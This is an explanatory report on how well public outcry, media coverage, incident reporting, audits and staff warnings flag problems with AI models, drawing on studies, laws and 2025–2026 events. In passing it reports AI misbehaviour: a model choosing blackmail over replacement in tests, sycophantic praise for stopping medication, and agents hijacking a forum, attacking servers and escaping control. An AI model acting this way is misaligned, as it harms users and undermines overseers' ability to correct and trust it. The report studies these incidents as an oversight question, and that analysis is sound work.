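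Public opposition to data centers had meanwhile made AI a riskier subject for politicians. Lichtenberg reports that polls by several organizations showed a majority turning against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict construction.

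This opposition probably made it safer for politicians to criticize AI companies, but people who object to their electricity bills do not necessarily fear extinction. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result does not show how many voters were thinking of Coxon's concern.

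Several other measures were already well advanced. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law in June. By the week of the post, the California legislature had passed two bills and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed them, so Coxon is very unlikely to have caused either. SB 813 provides for independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

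### Organized campaigns on both sides

The warnings also provoked a backlash. Within days, many accounts on X were calling people who warn about AI "doomers", left-wing activists or agents of the big AI companies. In Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group the Midas Project, Johnston tried to find out who was behind the attacks.

He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting these arguments. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", criticizing METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time and spiked right after Coxon's resignation.

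Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House or political organizations working for them. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The firm's two founders had given Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman another $25 million together, according to Gage.

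The analysis shows that people with a financial interest were prominent in the backlash, but it is weaker evidence that they coordinated it. Johnston looked for accounts that were already making these arguments, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. People who share an opinion also tend to post about it in the same week when it is in the news. He acknowledges that some of the most frequent posters had no known industry ties, that others had uncertain ones, and that a few critics on the left dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

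Evidence of payment came in November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles favorable to the industry, some of them attacking "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. One post with a disclosure named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and to Andreessen Horowitz's founders. The campaigns had run for over a year, so Coxon's post did not prompt them, but they show that the industry's side could use undisclosed promotion.

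Critics of the safety movement make the same accusation against it. Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), published in the Stanford Review, argues that effective altruists planned a campaign through a network of political committees, charities and research groups to get the government to impose a slowdown. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares safety evaluators to the experts who once advised social networks on disinformation. The foundation objects to METR partly because of the immigration views of METR's chief executive, which have no bearing on whether METR's tests are sound.

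The point about money is fair, and Johnston himself writes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk. By mid-October, Leading the Future had reported no new donations for a quarter, and Hashim and Irwin described safety groups as the major new source of election funding. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs as of November 6:

| Side | Spending | Share |
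|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI populist groups | $44.4 million | 61% |
| Groups backed by technology investors and executives | $27.9 million | 39% |

The first row combines two movements with different aims, since the populists are not mainly concerned with extinction. Both rows cover only election spending, not lobbying, payments to influencers or grants to research organizations, so they cannot show which side spent more overall. They also don't show how much of the attention to Coxon's post was organized, because Johnston tracked the accounts that attacked the warnings but not those that spread them.

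## Does public outcry pick out the right problems?

The complaints about ChatGPT's flattery and the reaction to Coxon's post show that an outcry can speed up action, but not whether people cry out about the right things. An *oversight signal* is information that alerts a company or government to a model that needs attention. Outcry can fail as such a signal if people raise the alarm over something minor or never notice something serious. The second failure is probably the larger one, since most recorded AI harms lead to no outcry.

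### How often do harms lead to an outcry?

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked for public outcry in 1,060 cases from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run collection of AI incidents based mainly on news reports. They counted protests, petitions, boycotts and online backlash as outcry, and found it in 95 cases (9%).

A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did most of the coding. It read a summary of each case and the linked articles, listed who had done what, and recorded which of ten kinds of action had occurred. On a sample of 200 that three people also coded, it matched them 87% of the time on actions. The 9% is a rough figure because outcries are uncommon, so even a small error rate could change the count substantially. If the model wrongly reported an outcry in 3% of the cases without one, about 30 of the 95 reported outcries would be mistakes.

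| What happened | Cases | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| Fines or other penalties | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
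| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

Statements were far more common than repairs. Xiao and colleagues give the share of cases with structural reform as 28% in one passage and 22% in another, so the counts of individual actions are more useful than their totals.

The researchers did not test whether cases with an outcry were more likely to end in repair. But the counts show that officials often act without an outcry. Even if every outcry had led to an investigation, at least 262 of the 357 investigations had no recorded outcry. Regulators and other government bodies took part in 220 of the investigations.

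Two of the cases suggest that the result depends little on what is at stake. FaceApp discontinued a filter for making faces "hot" after critics objected that it reinforced racist standards of beauty. The consulting firm McKinsey supplied a system for analyzing violence at New York's Rikers Island jail, and the system stayed in use even after the news organization ProPublica exposed it.

### Where is an outcry missing?

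The AI Incident Database, which Richards and colleagues studied, shows a similar pattern. It tags 48 incidents as having a response, but this count overstates how often companies answered. Only 5 of the 163 reports with that tag were official statements of the kind the editors wanted. The rest contained comments that companies gave to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators.

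Incidents with no known developer or operator were more likely to draw responses than those where it was clear which company was responsible. Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Those in which one organization both built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses.

Most of these anonymous cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude pictures of female classmates. Parents organized, one of the girls lobbied in Washington, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues think people acted because there was no legal remedy. The public had identified a serious problem, but Richards and colleagues point out that the debate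 was almost entirely about punishing whoever made the pictures and hardly touched the social media companies that let people share them anonymously.

Harm caused by government systems attracted much less debate. A man in Chicago spent nearly a year in detention on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. Wrongful arrest is a graver harm than most of what goes viral, yet the database contains several police cases like this and very few responses to them. The gap may partly reflect which articles the editors choose to add.

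### What do the news media emphasize?

News coverage influences which risks come to people's minds. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to categorize the negative effects of AI described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could count toward several categories.

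| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in only 7% of these articles, which is evidence against the common complaint that doomsday scenarios dominate AI news, at least before 2025. Allaham and colleagues were surprised that journalists wrote so little about cognitive risks, the closest match to the GPT-4o disputes, given how severe they can be.

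Nobody has an agreed measure of how large each risk is, so these shares cannot prove that the media had their priorities wrong. But coverage also varied with an outlet's politics, which would not happen if it depended only on the size of a risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%, while for environmental risk the figures were 0.7% and 2.4%.

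The comparison also covers only six of the twelve categories, because the researchers left out those on which GPT-4o was unreliable. One of the omitted categories covers faulty performance and safety failures, where many findings about model behavior would belong.

### Which complaints get results?

Attention alone often achieves little. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of a company or public body. It excludes general online discussion, so its cases are better organized than a typical viral complaint.

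Four of the disputes ended within the year they began. They concerned Britain's algorithm for grading A-level exams, Stanford's algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines, and two chatbots. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an easy alternative. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update that made its chatbot flatter users fits this pattern well, since the company could restore an earlier version in about a day.

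Well-known campaigns stalled where these conditions were absent. Google employees protested against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, but its terms prevent the company from withdrawing its services. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development threatened the business of a whole industry and concerned harm that had mostly not happened yet. Pi and colleagues conclude that a strong coalition cannot make up for the lack of a legal mechanism or a workable alternative.

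These conditions favor harms that are easy to trace and cheap to stop, and have little to do with how much a problem matters. A lawsuit accusing Workday's applicant-screening software of discrimination remains unresolved, partly because the alleged harm is spread over thousands of applicants and many employers. Even a victory can be slow to take effect. A 2017 settlement over how Idaho calculated people's Medicaid budgets required the state to replace its formula, and the state had still not finished in 2026.

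### A public audit that named companies

The best-known evidence that publicity can improve an AI product comes from facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the versions of these products available in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

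| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. This was not a true experiment, because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, and nobody had chosen the named companies at random. Still, Amazon's and Kairos's error rates in 2018 were about the same as the named companies' original rates, so the publicity probably caused much of the improvement.

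A viral screenshot gives a company much less information than the audit did. The audit used a fixed set of photographs and reported error rates, so the companies knew what to fix and outsiders could check whether they had fixed it.

Later experience has shown that such a success can be narrow. The audit tested software that guesses gender, but police use software that matches faces to identities. Pi and colleagues describe a case in which a false match led Detroit police to accuse a Black woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" instead of the technology. Publishing an audit also does not always get the problems fixed. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their AI hiring tools but not to correct the problems found, and critics cited by Xiao and colleagues say that companies can comply without changing anything important.

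### Outcry as a fire alarm

Political scientists have long debated whether complaints can replace inspection. In the early 1980s, many of them thought the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that Congress was supervising them through "fire-alarm" oversight, in which legislators set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain when something goes wrong. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators search for problems themselves, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2020).

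The argument for fire alarms is mainly that they save legislators time and money. Legislators who patrol spend much of their time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and because they can inspect only a sample, they may miss the violations that voters care about. With a fire alarm, other people search for violations at their own expense, and legislators step in only when somebody is upset enough to complain.

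None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy in April 2025, so the company was in effect relying on public complaints as a fire alarm. But McCubbins and Schwartz described alarms that Congress sets up deliberately, by giving people access to information and the right to challenge a decision. Someone who posts a screenshot has neither, and no rule requires the company to respond.

How much people can learn from an alarm also depends on how hard it is to sound. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) takes up this question in a later model. If complaining requires no effort or sacrifice, people will complain about trifles, and if it requires a lot, they will keep quiet about real problems. Most posts on X require almost none, though Coxon gave up equity when he resigned.

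Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, also misses harms that the people affected don't notice. A user whom a chatbot is drawing into a delusion may be delighted with it, and someone rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved. Legislators don't have to choose one method of oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

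### How a claim can grow by repetition

People can join a public outcry without having seen the problem themselves. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how this happens in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. Their explanation starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an *availability cascade*, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still.

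The process keeps going because people with little information of their own reasonably take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and because people with doubts go along with the claim, or say nothing, to avoid disapproval. Activists, companies and officials can set off a cascade deliberately by drawing attention to striking cases, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who do this "availability entrepreneurs".

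Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a site where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. After heavy rain brought the waste to public attention in the late 1970s, a resident named Lois Gibbs organized her neighbors and kept the story in the news. In January 1980 the Justice Department commissioned a study, which found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before other scientists had reviewed it, and The New York Times put it on the front page. A panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but by then this made little difference. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

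According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies discredited the chromosome findings, and nobody proved that the site had posed a significant risk. They also report that people who questioned the alarming data at the time risked being treated as accomplices in a cover-up. But the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a law before the story broke, so the cascade did not start the legislative effort. The Senate's AI safety bill was also under way before Coxon resigned.

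The blackmail story had some features of a cascade. Many people who repeated it had not read Anthropic's report, and each repetition made the behavior sound more ordinary. But outsiders had reproduced the related whistleblowing behavior, so the alarm about Claude had some support beyond repetition.

Cascade theory is hard to apply mainly because true claims spread by the same process as false ones, so knowing how a belief spread does not settle whether it is true. People are also tempted to see a cascade wherever many others believe something they doubt. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns to start cascades often do good by forcing neglected problems into the open, and they include the struggle for Black civil rights among their examples of cascades.

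Acting on a mistaken alarm can create new problems. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that every precaution creates some new hazard, and that people overlook this because the availability heuristic makes certain risks stand out "whatever their actual magnitude". In a small example from *FIGS*, an instruction that reduced flattery also reduced empathy.

### Can the media regulate AI companies?

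In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) study what determines whether publicity works or misleads. They use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common over time.

The model has two populations, creators and users. Creators make either safe or unsafe AI products, and safe ones cost more to make. Users can always adopt a product, never adopt one, or follow the advice of one of two kinds of media. Careful media investigate and are usually right, but users pay for the information. Careless media are free but only as accurate as a coin toss.

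The table shows each side's payoffs under one of the researchers' settings. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A creator gains 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product and loses 0.2 by making it safe. Careful media reduce the user's payoff by 0.05 and are right 90% of the time.

| User's strategy | User's result, safe product | User's result, unsafe product | Safe creator's result | Unsafe creator's result |
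|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Always adopt | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Follow careless media | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Follow careful media | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A safe creator earns more than an unsafe one only when users follow careful media, in which case the safe creator earns 0.16 and the unsafe one 0.04. In general, if *q* is the chance that the media are right, *b* the creator's gain from adoption and *c* the cost of safety, a safe creator earns *qb* − *c* and an unsafe one (1 − *q*)*b*. The safe creator therefore earns more if (2*q* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. At the values of *b* and *c* behind these payoffs, the media must be right more than 75% of the time, and this threshold rises with *c*.

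Once more than about 88% of products are safe, users do better by adopting every product than by paying for advice, so they stop consulting it. Unsafe products then become profitable again, and the cycle restarts. If fewer than about 30% of products are safe, even well-advised users do better by refusing every product.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting point. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million combinations of starting strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with only unsafe products that nobody adopted. In separate simulations where individuals occasionally switched strategy at random, populations could escape that state.

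The model shows that publicity can be enough to make safety profitable, but not that it is enough in practice. It covers only harm to the person using the product, and it assumes that each user follows a single source and that the media are equally likely to be wrong about safe and unsafe products. Real coverage may lean toward alarm or single out the most open company, as happened to Anthropic in May 2025. Such coverage could reward companies for secrecy instead of safety.

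### A worked example

Public outcry can help identify serious problems and still miss most of them. Suppose AI models show 1,000 problematic behaviors in a year, 50 serious and 950 minor, and that 30% of the serious ones and 5% of the minor ones go viral. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. About 24% of the viral behaviors would then be serious, compared with 5% of all behaviors, but 35 of the 50 serious ones would not go viral.

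On average, 15 serious and 47.5 minor behaviors then go viral, so 24% of the 62.5 viral cases are serious. That is nearly five times the 5% share among all behaviors. An outcry is therefore a good reason to investigate a behavior, even though about three in four viral cases are minor.

Now suppose that somebody checks each viral case with a test that confirms 90% of serious behaviors and wrongly confirms 10% of minor ones. It confirms 13.5 serious cases and 4.75 minor ones, which raises the serious share to about 74%. The same test could also serve as a patrol:

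| What gets checked | Checks | Serious cases confirmed | Minor cases confirmed | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral cases only | 62.5 | 13.5 | 4.75 | 74% |
| A random sample of the same size | 62.5 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 32% |
| All 1,000 behaviors | 1,000 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Checking viral claims finds almost five times as many serious problems as random inspection for the same effort, which is the advantage McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind. But 35 of the 50 serious behaviors never went viral, so checking viral claims will not find them. A lack of outcry is also poor evidence that a behavior is safe, because 3.7% of the 937.5 behaviors that did not go viral are serious, only slightly less than the 5% among all behaviors.

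The result depends mostly on how much more likely serious behaviors are to go viral than minor ones. If 15% of minor behaviors went viral because they were funny, the serious share of viral cases would fall from 24% to under 10%. If both kinds were equally likely to go viral, a viral behavior would be no more likely to be serious than any other.

How sure a company needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If 24% of viral cases reflect serious problems, acting on every case is worthwhile when fixing a serious problem does more than about three times as much good as a needless fix does harm. A rollback that takes a day could easily meet that standard. A permanent ban or a new law would usually need better evidence.

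### The case for and against listening

Public outcry is fast, as the ChatGPT rollback showed, and it requires almost nothing from the overseer. Millions of users also try things that no test team would think of.

The independence of public outcry may matter even more. The flattering update looked good by OpenAI's own numbers, but people outside the company had no stake in those numbers. But this independence has limits, because rival companies, campaigners and paid influencers also try to start outcries, and readers often cannot tell who is behind one.

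However, people share what they can see and what amuses or frightens them. ChatGPT's praise for an absurd business idea was easy to share as a screenshot, while the more worrying emails that OpenAI's leaders had received in March stayed private. Most users never notice behavior as rare and dull as "calculator hacking".

Fear also affects which problems get public attention. Claude's blackmail became famous, unlike its vulnerability to harmful instructions. The resignation post that spread furthest warned of death within a few years.

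An outcry also reflects the views of whichever users are angry at the time. OpenAI, for example, faced demands for less of GPT-4o's personality in April and more of it in August. Companies cannot learn from an outcry how a model is affecting the far larger number of people who post nothing.

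## What other channels exist, and how can a viral claim be checked?

Public outcry depends on how many people repeat a claim. But a company or government can also learn of a problem that has drawn no public attention, through flaw reports from outside researchers, mandatory incident reports, outside audits or warnings from staff.

| Channel | Who must act | How fast | What stays confidential | How it fails |
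|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw reports | An outside researcher, then the company | Often 90 days to fix a software flaw before publication | The flaw, until the company fixes it or time runs out | The company ignores the report or warns nobody else |
| Incident reports | The developer | 15 days in California, 2 to 15 in the EU | Usually the whole report | The company misses the incident, or the law does not cover it |
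| Outside audits | The company hires an auditor and gives it access | Weeks to months | Most of the evidence | The auditor depends on the company it examines |
| Staff warnings | An employee, then managers or officials | No fixed deadline | Company secrets and often the employee's name | Staff fear for their jobs, and outsiders cannot check their claims |

### Flaw reports from outside researchers

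Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker privately and wait, often 90 days, before publishing. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report.

The custom fits AI models less well. A model may misbehave in one run out of fifty, so a useful report has to include the full prompt, the model version and the number of attempts. Fixes can also take longer than 90 days. Anthropic needed about five months to release a model that never attempted blackmail in its tests.

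Outsiders sometimes find problems that a company has kept to itself. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), researchers investigating the case suggest that OpenAI knew by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI acted on the problem but did not tell the public for at least two months.

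### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

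The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which sets deadlines from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

These deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of the July attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in October OpenAI disclosed two more incidents that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened.

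SB 53's definitions also leave gaps. As enacted in 2025, the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent breaking into another company's servers would not by itself meet that test, although the incident might still be reportable on other grounds, such as the agent deceiving its developer.

OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed six safety incidents on September 16 and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The disclosures were the first under a new framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. They came a week after Blumenthal's letter and eight days after Coxon's resignation post, so outside pressure may have hastened them. But state attorneys general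 had been questioning OpenAI since early August, and the company could have been preparing the framework for weeks.

When publication is voluntary, outsiders cannot tell how much is missing. OpenAI published at least ten cases between mid-September and mid-October, according to two articles by Forlini. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) describes a November 16 complaint in which the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of them all. The two figures may not be comparable, since one published case could cover several losses of control. The complaint also gives only the state's side.

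Private notices can help the people affected even when the public learns little. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). An organization that receives such a notice knows to check its own systems, which it would not learn from a viral post about rogue agents.

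The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had followed up on the incidents by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the EU's reporting duty may not cover the testing stage, when several of these agents escaped.

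### Outside audits

An auditor can look for problems that nobody has reported. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced deadlines for the September accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

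Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

Companies have a mixed record on such promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

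The scores are based on what each company had published by the end of 2024, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. Wang and colleagues see this as a fault in the commitments themselves, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They recommend precise promises that the public can verify. The new deadlines are precise, but verifying that a company has hired an auditor is much easier than verifying that the audit was thorough.

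Outside investigators can produce results within weeks when they get access. OpenAI brought in METR to examine the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed on August 4 that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests. Both actions involved real outside accounts and services, and the tasks required neither. Irregular, a firm that evaluates OpenAI's models, found a separate incident.

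### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Employees can see problems long before an auditor does, but they risk their jobs by speaking up. In early October 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They posted a letter about their dismissal on October 8, and OpenAI replied the next day.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said of the researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information was involved.

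The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The three also fear that how OpenAI communicated about the firings has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

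Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigator. To settle the dispute, a reader would need to see the policy, the messages and OpenAI's investigation file. Without those records, describing the researchers in a headline as fired "in dispute over AI risks" leans toward their account, since OpenAI denies that safety was the issue.

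SB 53 may offer little protection in such a case. It covers certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate it. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which protects employees better but still leaves the company to judge complaints about itself.

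### Social media posts as research data

Researchers can also measure opinion beyond the loudest posts that dominate public outcry, by collecting posts systematically and counting each one once, however many people saw it. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, a team mostly employed at Google, did this with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026.

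They chose the 1,000 Reddit forums with the highest shares of posts about harm from AI. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, flagged about 575,000 posts as describing such harm, summarized each one and extracted the specific complaints. It then merged similar complaints in stages into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned posts to them. Two researchers checked samples by hand:

| Task | Sample | Result |
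|---|---|---|
| Finding posts about AI harm | 100 posts, half of them flagged | 70% of flagged posts were correct, and the model found 97% of the harm posts in the sample |
| Summarizing the harm | 100 posts | 93% factual, 96% included the main harm |
| Assigning categories | 60 posts with 129 labels | 89.2% of labels correct |

The 97% is easy to misread because unflagged posts are far more common on Reddit than flagged ones. It implies that the model missed one harm post among the 50 unflagged posts in the sample. This collection has up to 5.1 million unflagged posts. If 2% of those are harm posts, the model missed about 100,000 and found only about 80% of all harm posts. One error in 50 is also too few to precisely estimate the rate, which could be well below 1% or as high as 11%.

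About 170,000 of the flagged posts may not describe AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted many false alarms to avoid missing unusual complaints. User frustration, much of it about routine problems, was the largest category, at 45% of flagged posts.

About 1.5% of the flagged posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This suggests the method can detect a real event, but the #Keep4o campaign had already made that event widely known. The method may be more useful for slow trends. For example, complaints about misleading claims for AI tools made up a steadily growing share of posts. Many of these complaints came from people whose employers had adopted the tools too early.

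Some of that growth may come from how the researchers chose the forums. They used posts from May and June 2026, the last two months of the study, so they were less likely to include forums where complaints had faded by then. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues report that the effects of product changes appeared in the data within days, but they analyzed the posts afterwards and did not test whether a company using the method live would have noticed in time.

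### Six steps for checking a viral claim

A company, journalist or official can check a single claim about a model in six steps:

1. Find the original post, transcript or report.
2. Recover the setup and the denominator: what the model had been told, which tools it had, and how many attempts it took to get the result.
3. Identify the model version, since a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes.
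4. Reproduce the behavior by sending the same prompts many times in new conversations, then change one detail at a time.
5. Estimate how often it happens in use.
6. Match the response to the severity of the harm and to how easily the response can be undone.

A good example to check is the exchange in California's legislative record in which ChatGPT praised a user for stopping medication. The committee's staff took it from CNN, so checking it would start with tracing CNN's source and asking the user for the whole conversation. Earlier messages or saved instructions might have told ChatGPT to be supportive. The user might also have tried several messages and posted only the worst reply.

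The reply's date would help identify the version that produced it. A reply from the weekend of April 26–27, 2025 most likely came from the flattering update. A reply from early April would have come from the version OpenAI later restored, so the rollback would not have fixed the problem.

During that weekend, a journalist could have tried to reproduce the reply. If 12 of 20 new conversations had produced praise for stopping the medication, the true rate for that message would probably have been between 36% and 81%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out a fluke. The journalist should also have tried a version in which a doctor had advised the user to stop, because praise might then be reasonable. Outsiders can no longer run this test, since OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

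Only OpenAI could have estimated how often bad replies occurred in actual use, by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations in which users mentioned stopping medication. As a hypothetical example, if users mentioned this in one conversation in 50,000 and 60% of the replies were bad, there would be 1,200 bad replies in every 100 million conversations.

Stopping some medications suddenly is dangerous, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version in about a day. It had good reason to act as soon as it could reproduce the reply, without waiting to estimate how often such replies occurred. It could also have added the message to its launch tests, which later included sycophancy. At that point, a journalist could have reported that ChatGPT often praised this message, but not that it often endangered patients. A legislative committee has months to prepare a bill, so its staff could have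 asked OpenAI how often such replies occurred before citing the exchange.

### Limiting distortion at the source

Researchers can make this work easier by putting the main conditions in the sentence that people are most likely to copy. Anthropic's blackmail result fits into one post: "In a fictional test that left it two options, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail over accepting replacement in 84% of runs." This omits the instruction in the prompt and the fact that the replacement shared Claude's values, but keeps the fictional setting, the lack of alternatives and what the 84% is a percentage of. Bowman's whistleblowing thread went wrong partly because its conditions were in one post and its most striking claim in the next.

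Press services can add context before a story runs. The Science Media Centre, a British organization, collects comments from named experts and sends them to journalists. On September 29, 2026, it published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* of a new model over safety concerns. Some comments answered set questions, such as whether the flaws posed a genuine risk to the public.

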